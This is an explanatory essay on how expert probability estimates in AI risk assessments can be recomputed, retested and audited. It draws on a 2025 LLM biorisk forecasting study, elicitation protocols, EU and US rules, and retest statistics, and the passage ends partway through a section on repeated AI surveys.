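# Reproducibility and Auditability of Expert Probability Estimates in AI Risk Assessments

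## Expert probabilities in AI risk assessments

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for probabilities or other uncertain quantities when there is too little data to calculate them. Nuclear engineers have relied on it for decades, and researchers now use it to estimate the dangers of advanced AI. An *elicited probability* is based on somebody's judgement rather than a count of past events. An insurer who puts a driver's yearly chance of an accident at 4% can point to records of thousands of similar drivers, but a virologist who puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% has no comparable data, so anyone who wants to check her figure has to ask how she arrived at it. Much of the answer is in the *elicitation protocol*, the written procedure for choosing the experts, briefing them, asking the questions and combining the answers.

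### From a test score to a chance of harm

AI developers test their models before release. The results show what a model can do under test conditions, but a regulator needs to know how much more likely a disaster becomes once people can use the model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. Test scores don't show who would misuse the model, against what target, or how.

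A *risk model* fills that gap. It is a chain or network of events leading to a harm, in which each step carries a probability or a quantity. In the version that Murray and colleagues built at the nonprofit SaferAI, four factors multiply:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The third factor is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step, because an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Suppose ten groups each make one attempt every ten years, for a total of one attempt a year. Each attempt has three steps, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10% (each given that the step before it worked), which multiply to 1%. The model then gives a baseline risk, without AI, of one success per century on average. If an AI system raises the chance of the middle step from 20% to 40%, the rate doubles to one success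 every 50 years. If the system also leads twice as many groups to try, the rate doubles again to one every 25 years.

*Uplift* is the usual word for such an increase, either in a person's chance of completing a harmful task or in the resulting risk. A good experiment might measure something close to the middle step, but no test of the model measures how many groups will decide to try, so someone has to estimate it. Murray and colleagues developed their method on cyberattacks. They ask experts for a best guess and a range for how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

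Older safety fields had a firmer basis for their probability estimates. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study broke nuclear plant failure into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take that study as a model in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, but they warn that the approach assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. Nobody can do that yet for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings.

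The amount of available data also differs between risks. Experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that no equivalent exists for biological attacks, because the base rate of sophisticated modern attempts is effectively zero.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because fifty years without a catastrophe would hardly help distinguish between two estimates that differ fivefold. The probability of fifty such years is about 86% if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, and about 47% if it is 1.5%.

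Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers because a forecast of "significantly" higher risk is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can be checked a few years later. Numerical estimates are also needed to apply limits on risk, such as the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. But numbers can suggest false precision, since a panel's estimate of 1.5% looks the same as a 1.5% calculated from accident statistics. As a compromise, the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues sorts likelihoods into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands reflect the uncertainty better, but a fivefold rise in risk can go unnoticed if it stays within a single band.

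### The 2025 biorisk study

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports a study of expert probability estimates by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies how well people predict. The study concerned biological risks from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. According to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, specialist workshops and think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The study also included 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting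 tournaments.

Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first without conditions and then under each of thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, an AI system matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about experiments. Participants also estimated how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled a stated share of non-experts to complete a difficult virology task.

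| What the experts were to assume | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete the difficult task | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Under the second, the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, the two together would undo about nine tenths of the rise from 0.3% to 1.25%. The generalists' answers on the AI scenarios resembled the experts'.

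The event is defined as killing at least 100,000 people, so a rise of 1.2 percentage points in its annual probability, from 0.3% to 1.5%, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A government that believed this estimate could reasonably spend a lot to avoid that increase.

The 1.5% is an answer to a conditional question, so it does not isolate the effect of the AI system. A respondent who imagines AI matching top virologists in early 2026, the date in the question, may also imagine faster progress in every other field, and that progress could account for part of the rise.

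Timing also complicates the 1.5% estimate. Most participants expected AI to reach the top team's level on the virology test only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how teams of virologists score, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top-performing team in April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% estimate had therefore been met by the time the study came out. The experts gave that estimate for a situation most of them thought was years away, and they might well change it, in either direction, after learning how wrong they were about the date. Most forecasters lowered their epidemic estimates slightly after seeing the results of a later laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

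### Three common protocols

The oldest of the usual protocols is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer the questions separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the facilitator usually reports the median of the last round. The summaries are anonymous so that experts are not swayed by the seniority or forcefulness of whoever gave an answer. The method's weakness is that experts may move towards the middle of the group simply because it is the middle, without having learned anything.

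IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Murray and colleagues, who follow it, class it as a modified Delphi. Each expert first studies the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up misreadings of the question and share evidence. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these second estimates by a formula, often a simple average. Unlike a classic Delphi, IDEA includes direct discussion and normally stops after two rounds.

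The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework at the University of Sheffield. Like IDEA, it begins with private judgements. For an uncertain quantity, each expert might name a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then values that divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves side by side, and the group discusses why they differ. The facilitator then asks the experts to agree on a single curve for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, which they need not all believe themselves. Because the experts negotiate this final curve, whereas IDEA combines their estimates arithmetically, the result depends more on the facilitator's skill. The framework includes standard forms for recording what the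 group did.

### What current rules ask of a risk estimate

No regulator has chosen among these protocols. The most detailed rules are European. The European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign the code use it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

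The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. This category covers biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a developer may give a percentage range, write "moderate", or pair "unlikely" with "high" impact. The chapter mentions expert panels only as one optional way of gathering information.

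Methods must be at least "state of the art". The chapter's glossary defines that phrase as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice, but names no method. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Formal standards do not settle the question either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones.

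The chapter requires more detailed documentation of model tests than of expert panels. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with its risk estimates, a justification for them, and its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. For tests of the model itself, the developer must also describe how it ran and scored them and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The chapter has no comparable requirement for expert panels. Developers must keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply them on request. An elicitation would presumably count as one of those processes, but no provision mentions the wording of the questions or the individual answers.

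The glossary has the most detailed treatment of reproducibility, which it defines as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate them. The definition covers only "model evaluation results". A developer that signs the Code therefore promises reproducible tests, but may then convert the test scores into a risk estimate using a judgement that need not be reproducible.

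American law requires less. California's SB 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act does not require them to express a risk as a probability or to describe how experts arrived at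 one. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a sincere guess would probably qualify. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act will add little on this point when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Senate's text of the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so the procedures must be written down,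 but they need not record who estimated what. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

With so much latitude, developers tend to publish numbers about the model and state their conclusions about harm in words. The frameworks that Murray and colleagues surveyed in 2025 tie safeguards to levels of capability, and attempts across the field to quantify risk often stop at benchmark scores. The survey covered companies' general frameworks, not their risk reports for individual models, so some reports may well contain estimated probabilities. The EU Code requires developers to include outside evaluators' reports where they are available, and these may in time show how well both verbal and numerical conclusions hold up.

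Suppose a developer sends the AI Office a report in which an expert panel puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1.5% with the model on the market and 0.4% with safeguards. The reviewer has to decide whether the safeguards are enough, but she was not present when the panel made its estimates and cannot wait to see whether a catastrophe happens. What would she need in order to rely on those figures?

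## What "reproducible" can mean for a judgement

People use "reproducible" for at least four different checks on an estimate like the panel's 1.5%. Someone could redo the panel's arithmetic, put the same question to the same experts a few months later, put it to new experts, or run a new study with a different protocol. An estimate can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Four ways to repeat an estimate

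*Recomputation* means obtaining the published result again from the recorded individual answers and the stated calculation, without any new judgement. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, and a report gives "the panel's estimate" as 1.3%. A reader who takes the median gets 0.3%, and she cannot recompute the published figure unless she knows that it is the arithmetic mean. If she knows this and still gets a different number, the report contains an error or leaves out a step, such as dropping an expert or correcting an answer. In that case 1.3% could still be a good estimate of the risk, but nobody outside the team would know where it came from. Passing the check proves little about the quality of the estimate, because the average of five careless guesses can be recomputed just as easily.

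*Test-retest reliability* is how closely experts' answers match their own earlier answers to the same question when the evidence has not changed. If a virologist says 0.2% in March and 2% in June, and nothing relevant has happened in the meantime, something other than evidence changed her answer. She may have read the question differently, or a news story may have been on her mind. The difference does not show which answer is better, and she may have thought more about the June one. If the evidence did change, a new answer is not a failure.

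*Between-panel agreement* is how closely two separately recruited panels agree on the same question under the same protocol. If one panel estimates 0.3% and the other 3%, the result depends heavily on whom the organisers recruited. This can happen even when both panels work carefully, because small panels drawn from a field split between two schools of thought will contain different mixtures of them. Agreement can also mislead, since members of both panels may have learned from the same papers and share the same mistakes.

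The widest check is *between-protocol agreement*, or how closely a new study with a different protocol matches the original. The new study might use a Delphi process instead of IDEA, or elicit the probability of each step towards an epidemic instead of the probability of the epidemic itself. A mismatch means either that the answer depends on the method or that the questions differed subtly, but it doesn't show which method is at fault. A match is stronger evidence for the estimate than in the other checks because the two studies have less in common, though both sets of experts could still be wrong.

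### A model of why answers differ

To compare these checks, an analyst needs a scale for disagreement, and percentage points work badly for small probabilities. Experts who say 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold, but their estimates are only 0.9 percentage points apart. The gap is the same between experts who say 50% and 50.9%, who practically agree.

*Log-odds* avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here to base 10. A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −3, 1% has about −2, and 50% has 0. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds by ten. It also multiplies small probabilities by about ten, because they nearly equal their odds. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the biorisk study is an increase of 0.7.

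The logarithm of the probability would also show tenfold differences, but log-odds have two further advantages. Every log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%, so adding an error to an answer never produces an impossible probability. Log-odds also treat an event and its absence alike, so moving from 1% to 0.1% is as large a step as moving from 99% to 99.9%.

The log-odds scale cannot represent an answer of exactly 0%, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the choice between 0.01% and 0.0001% can shift the panel's average. Log-odds also do not measure what is at stake. The gap between 0.001% and 0.01% is about as large as the gap between 1% and 10%, but for an event that kills 100,000 people, the first gap amounts to 9 expected deaths and the second to 9,000.

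On this scale, a simple model splits each answer into five parts:

answer = common value + protocol + panel + expert + occasion

The common value is the average answer the analyst would get by running every acceptable protocol with every acceptable panel many times. It can differ from the true probability, since a whole profession can be too optimistic. The protocol term is the shift in everyone's answers caused by how the organisers asked, for instance through the wording or the briefing material. The panel term is a shift shared by the members of one panel, who may come from the same few laboratories or have heard the same persuasive colleague during the discussion. The expert term is one person's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than the rest of the panel. The occasion term covers whatever makes that person answer differently on another day. The last four terms average to zero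 across all possible protocols, panels, experts and occasions, and are independent in the model, so the variance of a single answer is the sum of their variances.

The four checks differ in which terms they allow to change. Suppose the organisers average the log-odds of *n* experts. The variance of the gap between two panels under the same protocol is then

2 × (panel variance + (expert variance + occasion variance) ÷ *n*)

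If the protocol is also new, its variance is added to the panel variance inside the brackets. The table below uses invented but plausible standard deviations of 0.3 for protocol, 0.2 for panel, 0.6 for expert and 0.2 for occasion. With these values, an expert one standard deviation above her panel would give about four times its typical odds. The "typical gap" is one standard deviation of the difference between the two results, and about a third of repeats would show a larger gap.

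| Check | What changes | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Nothing | None |
| Same 20 experts asked again | Occasion | 1.2-fold |
| New panel of 20, same protocol | Panel, experts, occasion | 2.2-fold |
| New panel of 20, different protocol | Protocol, panel, experts, occasion | 3.5-fold |

Increasing each panel to 200 experts reduces the typical gap between panels under the same protocol only from 2.2-fold to 1.9-fold. Dividing by *n* shrinks the expert and occasion terms but not the panel term, which reflects influences shared by the whole panel, such as recruitment through the same professional network.

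The model also shows that a single study provides little evidence about the stability of its own result. All the members of a panel share the same protocol and panel terms, so neither term affects the spread of their answers. In the example, an analyst who used only that spread would estimate the typical error of the average (measured against the common value) at 1.4-fold, when it is really 2.4-fold. The biorisk study provides slightly more evidence than a single panel would, because the researchers could compare the experts' answers on the AI scenarios with the generalists' answers, which were similar. But the generalists were a different kind of panel, so the comparison does not show how a second group of biologists would have answered.

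Real panels are more complicated than the model. If a disease outbreak in the news pushes up every expert's answer in the same week, averaging over 20 people does not remove the occasion term. Some experts may also react more strongly than others to a change of protocol.

### What official standards require

In the United States, Congress told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set quality standards for the information that federal agencies publish. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) set a stricter standard for "influential" information, which must be "capable of being substantially reproduced". Information is influential if an agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Analytic results meet the standard if an independent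 analyst who applied identical methods to the same data would get similar results. OMB tolerates less imprecision in more important information.

This standard requires that the analysis can be recomputed. OMB does not require a new experiment, test or sample before an agency publishes, and nobody has to carry out the reanalysis as long as somebody could. Some commenters wanted a standard of "confirmation", but OMB rejected it as too stringent for analytic results because an agency's study of a major rule is often the only formal analysis of its subject. John Graham, who ran OMB's regulatory office at the time, described the requirement as "Show me what numbers or assumptions you have used" (National Research Council, *Ensuring the Quality of Data Disseminated by the Federal Government*, 2003).

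OMB expected the main benefit to come from seeing how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, more than from catching errors. In the five-expert example, a reader who has the individual answers can see that using the mean instead of the median changes the result more than fourfold.

The guidelines have no explicit rule for analyses that rest on expert judgement, but two provisions affect them. The first excludes opinions from the definition of "information", provided the agency makes clear that it is presenting someone else's opinion and not fact. An agency could therefore publish a panel's 1.5% estimate as the panel's opinion without having to meet the standard. The exclusion no longer applies once the agency adopts the estimate in its own influential risk assessment.

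The second provision separates analytic results from the original data behind them, and lets agencies decide, in consultation with scientists, which kinds of data must be reproducible. The experts' individual answers are most naturally read as the original data. If so, an outsider must be able to recompute the median, but the agency may decide whether a second panel must be able to produce similar answers. OMB leaves this open because some data are impossible or unethical to generate again, such as the radiation exposures after the Chernobyl accident. That reason hardly applies to expert panels, since recruiting another one is expensive but usually possible.

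The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later considered how the standard applies to elicitation. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which is staff advice and not agency policy, has a section on how elicitations can be "transparent, defensible, and reproducible". The section's answer is the agency's information quality guidelines and peer review by people who can follow the process. It does not mention a second panel. Elsewhere, the paper recommends an appendix with every elicited probability, which would make recomputation possible.

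More recent guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) defines reproducibility differently, as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis through multiple methods and consistently reach results that confirm or refute it. For an elicitation, this is closest to between-protocol agreement. The guidance uses "replicability" for repeating a study with the same methods and conditions and getting the same result, which suggests asking a panel again. But the U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* describes replicability as performing the same *analysis* with the same methods, which a team might satisfy by rerunning a spreadsheet. A developer that calls its panel's estimate "reproducible" could thus mean that an outsider can redo the calculations, or that several different kinds of study produced similar results.

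In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on expert judgement in nuclear safety, set out four principles as a standard specifically for experts. According to Research Outreach's summary, he reasoned that expert data must undergo the same quality controls as any other data to count as scientific.

- Scrutability: reviewers can inspect all the data, including the experts' names and individual assessments, and all the tools used to process them, and competent reviewers can reproduce the results.
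- Empirical control: the analyst checks the experts' numerical assessments against observed facts.
- Neutrality: the method of evaluating and combining answers encourages experts to state their true opinions.
- Fairness: the analyst does not prejudge the experts before processing their answers.

A panel would breach neutrality if it rewarded members for being close to the group's median, because an expert with an unusual view would do better by hiding it. It would breach fairness if the analyst gave a famous professor double weight because of her reputation. Under Cooke's approach, she could earn extra weight only by doing well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn.

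Cooke's standard is stricter than OMB's because it requires the experts to be named and their estimates to be tested against reality. But none of its four principles, including scrutability, requires a second panel or a second round of questions to the first one. The fairness principle applies only to experts already on the panel. By then the organisers have made a judgement about everyone they did not invite, and that judgement is part of the panel term in the variance model.

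### Can anyone reproduce a belief?

Some would say that these standards are right to stop at recomputation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* describes expert judgement as "an informed opinion or belief", and it seems odd to ask anyone to replicate a belief.

1. An elicited probability reports how strongly one person believes something at one time.
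2. Two people can have the same evidence, reason without error and still hold a belief with different strengths.
3. One person can rightly change her mind.
4. A failure to reproduce a result counts against it only if the difference is a sign that something went wrong.
5. By premises 2 and 3, a difference between two beliefs need not be a sign that anything went wrong.
6. Therefore a failure to reproduce an elicited probability does not count against it.

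Premise 2 comes from the subjective theory of probability, which Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed in the twentieth century. The theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent, so someone who gives an epidemic a 1% chance must give its absence 99%, but evidence alone need not determine the 1%. Other philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports only one degree of belief. The reply to the argument does not depend on which view is right.

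Premise 3 is plainly true, and it matters in practice. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) discusses going back to the same experts as test data on a new machine come in. An analyst can also update the experts' earlier probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If an expert's new answer differs from the calculated one, she may have been inconsistent, or the statistical model may have filtered out something she was right to notice. This defence covers only changes made for a reason, so an expert who moves from 0.2% to 2% with no new evidence or argument cannot appeal to it.

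Even if a single expert's belief can't be reproduced, the figure an agency uses can be tested for reproducibility, because it comes from a whole elicitation protocol that anyone with enough money can run again. Opinion polls work the same way. A voter's intention is personal and may change tomorrow, but two good polls of the same electorate in the same week should roughly agree. If they differ by 20 points, nobody should rely on either until someone has explained the gap.

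The comparison with polling is imperfect, because a pollster can draw a random sample from a known electorate, but nobody has a list of everyone qualified to judge the risk of an engineered epidemic. The organisers therefore must say whose views the panel is meant to represent. For the NRC, an elicitation aims to capture the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. Organisers can test whether a panel has done this by convening a second panel from the same community.

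Unlike a person betting her own money, an agency also has to justify its decision to people who disagree. Bedford and colleagues observe that manufacturers, their clients and regulators may use the same data to support opposite sides of a decision. They trace Cooke's idea of "rational consensus" to this situation, in which different parties have to adopt a common view of the uncertainties. An AI developer and a regulator are in much the same position. The developer has no reason to accept a costly safeguard because of a 1.5% estimate if other experts would probably have said 0.2%, and the regulator has no reason to waive the safeguard because of a 0.2% estimate if other experts would probably have said 1.5%.

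The argument shows that individual experts need not agree, and that organisers should not try to make them. It is easy to produce stable answers artificially. If the briefing material mentions 1% as a reference value, or all the experts come from one laboratory, the answers will probably cluster and may do so in every repeat. Reviewers should want to know how large the variation is, without assuming that less is better.

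### Auditability, and two hard cases

An estimate is *auditable* if someone outside the team can trace the published figure back through the calculation to the experts' individual answers, reasons and evidence, and can check that the team followed its stated procedure. An audit examines one completed study, whereas three of the four reproducibility checks need new answers from experts. Only the fourth, recomputation, is part of both auditing and reproducibility.

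The reasons behind an estimate matter as much as the arithmetic. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) adopts Weinstein's definition, under which a claim counts as an expert opinion only if the expert provides a strong justification for it. By that definition, an estimate of 1.5% given without justification is not an expert opinion, even if it comes from an expert.

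Suppose a panel of twelve virologists estimates a probability of 1.5% and records its recruitment criteria, its briefing, each member's answer and reasons, and the calculation. Two more panels follow the same protocol and arrive at 0.2% and 6%. The first panel's records are still useful because they may show that the disagreement comes down to one question, such as whether an amateur could get a working virus from synthetic DNA. If members who think so answer around 8% and the rest around 0.1%, each panel's figure mainly reflects how many members of each camp it contained. The reviewer should then set the 1.5% aside, consider both possibilities, and ask for an experiment on the disputed step. A wide split in the first panel's answers would have been a sign that other panels might disagree, but only running another panel could show how much the result varies.

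Now suppose that three panels give estimates between 1.2% and 1.8%, and that their members give nearly the same answers three months later. The developer publishes only the medians because the experts relied on confidential information. From these alone, the reviewer can't tell whether the panels agree because they saw the same strong evidence or because most of their members had read the 2025 biorisk study and remembered its 1.5% figure.

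In some fields a track record would solve the problem. People can rely on a weather service's forecasts without knowing how it makes them, because it rains about as often as forecast. No such record exists for forecasts of epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The reviewer would also not know when to stop trusting the figure. If a laboratory trial later found that AI gave novices little help with a difficult step, she could not tell whether the 1.5% should fall, because she would not know whether the experts had assumed that AI would help with that step.

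## Asking the same experts again

A reviewer who doubts a panel's 1.5% estimate can ask the same experts again before paying for a second panel. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, treat giving the same answer on unchanged evidence as part of coherence. People rarely repeat an estimate exactly, so the reviewer needs a measure of how much the experts' answers changed.

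### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of test-retest reliability is the *intraclass correlation*. It compares how much experts differ from one another with how much each expert differs from herself:

intraclass correlation = expert variance ÷ (expert variance + occasion variance)

These are the expert and occasion terms of the earlier variance model. With the standard deviations assumed there (0.6 and 0.2), the coefficient is 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.90. It equals 1 if every expert repeats her answer exactly.

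Nobody observes the two variances directly. If each expert answers *k* times, an analyst can estimate the coefficient as

(*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1) × *W*)

*W* is the variance of an expert's answers around her own average, averaged over all the experts. *B* is *k* times the variance of those personal averages. The formula subtracts *W* from *B* because the personal averages still contain some occasion noise, which makes the experts look more different than they are. This "one-way" version of the formula counts a shift by the whole panel as a failure to repeat.

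The table shows two invented panels of five experts. Each expert in the second panel changes her answer by the same factor as her counterpart in the first.

| Expert | Wide panel, first and second answers | Narrow panel, first and second answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.3%, 0.6% |
| B | 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.3%, 0.3% |
| C | 0.5%, 0.3% | 0.5%, 0.3% |
| D | 1%, 2% | 0.5%, 1% |
| E | 5%, 3% | 1%, 0.6% |
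| Intraclass correlation | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Typical change | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |

On the log-odds scale, the wide panel has *B* = 0.67 and *W* = 0.029, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.92. By a common rule of thumb in clinical research, anything above 0.9 is excellent. Yet two of the five experts doubled their estimates and two cut theirs by two fifths. The median fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, entirely because expert C, who happened to hold the middle estimate, lowered it. A regulator with a limit of 0.4% would have rejected the model after the first round and approved it after the second.

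The coefficient is high because the experts disagree widely. Their first answers span a factor of 50, so a twofold change barely alters who is high and who is low. The members of the narrow panel change their answers just as much, but their first answers span a factor of only about three, so the coefficient drops to 0.38. If all five experts had said 0.3% both times, the coefficient would be undefined (zero divided by zero), even though their answers would be perfectly consistent.

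An ordinary correlation between the first and second answers would be a worse measure. If every expert in the wide panel doubled her first answer, the correlation would be almost 1, because the experts would keep their order and spacing. The one-way coefficient would fall, but only to 0.89. A report on a retest should therefore also include the typical change in an expert's answer and the change in the panel's combined result. The typical change in the table is the root mean square of the five changes in log-odds, converted back into a factor.

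### Occasion noise

Psychologists call variation in one person's judgement of the same case *occasion noise*. The best measurements in this area come from students, whose repeated estimates were not very consistent. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments with 59, 84, 69 and 111 participants, the first two from earlier work by members of the same team. Participants answered every question three times. In three experiments, the questions were about the weather on a random day in England. In the fourth, they were about one-off future events, such as an early UK general election, which are closer to what risk panels judge.

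A participant's repeated answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. The team fitted a curve to each of the four experiments, relating the variance of the repeated answers to their average. The curves imply a standard deviation of 17 to 26 percentage points for an average of 50%, and 7 to 9 points for an average of 10%, which is nearly as large as that average.

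The participants had no time to learn anything relevant. In the first experiment they gave 120 answers in about half an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The noise also seems to come more from thinking than from typing errors. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people combined several uncertain cues into one prediction. Noise that built up as they combined the cues explained almost all of their departures from the ideal answer, while misreading the cues and slips in responding explained little. If that holds for risk estimates, a better survey form will not remove the noise.

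Sundh and colleagues explain the pattern by *mental sampling*. On this account, someone judging the chance of rain recalls or imagines a few similar days, counts the wet ones, and pulls the proportion towards the middle because so few days are weak evidence. The amount of variation suggests that participants used only about three to seven instances per judgement. They note that random error on the log-odds scale could also produce a similar pattern if its standard deviation were above about 0.8. Assuming they used natural logarithms, that threshold is about 0.35 in the base-10 units used here, well above the 0.2 in the earlier example.

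It is unclear how much of this carries over to a panel that estimates a 0.3% risk of an epidemic. The fitted curves can't be used for risks that low, because they reach zero variance at averages between 4% and 8% and give impossible negative values below that. Participants in the first experiment could also enter only whole percentages. Under the sampling theory, an expert who imagined six possible versions of 2028, each with a 0.3% chance of an epidemic, would find no epidemic in any of them about 98% of the time. Her answers would be very stable, but they would be almost as stable if the risk were 0.03%.

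Specialists presumably don't estimate rare events this way. They can start from a historical rate, multiply the steps of a risk model, or look up what they wrote last time. They also take longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys. Specialists are therefore probably steadier than students answering every 15 seconds, but only a retest of specialists can show by how much.

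### Ice-sheet experts, two years apart

Climate science has one of the few published elicitations that questioned the same experts twice. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 leading researchers in 2010 to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same 11 main questions again in 2012. The organisers asked them not to look at their old responses, and all said they had not. The organisers also asked each expert whether their views had changed significantly, to see how stable the answers were among those who said their views had not.

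The pooled results of the two surveys correlated at 0.988, which Bamber and Aspinall take as evidence of "collective robustness". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation compares pooled distributions and does not measure how far individual experts moved. An ordinary correlation can also stay near 1 while important numbers change. The central estimate for West Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise in 2100 hardly changed, but the upper limit, which matters most to someone designing a sea wall, rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year.

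Bamber and Aspinall read the increase as a sign that more experts were taking a collapse of the ice sheet's marine sections seriously. That may be right, since two years is long enough for new observations to change minds. But without a record of which findings changed each expert's estimates, it's hard to rule out that a few people just gave wider ranges the second time.

In another question, the experts judged whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variability. When the analysts weighted all experts equally, the average probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both years. When they gave more weight to experts who had done better on four seed questions, it rose from 34% to 50%. How stable the same experts' answers looked therefore depended on the aggregation rule. One likely reason is that performance weighting concentrates influence on a few experts, so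 one person's change of mind counts for more. A retest should combine the second set of answers using the aggregation rule that produced the published figure.

### Two AI surveys that asked twice

The nearest equivalent for AI risk is the follow-up to the survey about the wet-lab trial, in which novices attempted virology-related tasks with or without language models. The Forecasting Research Institute first surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Among other things, it asked them for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median among those 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

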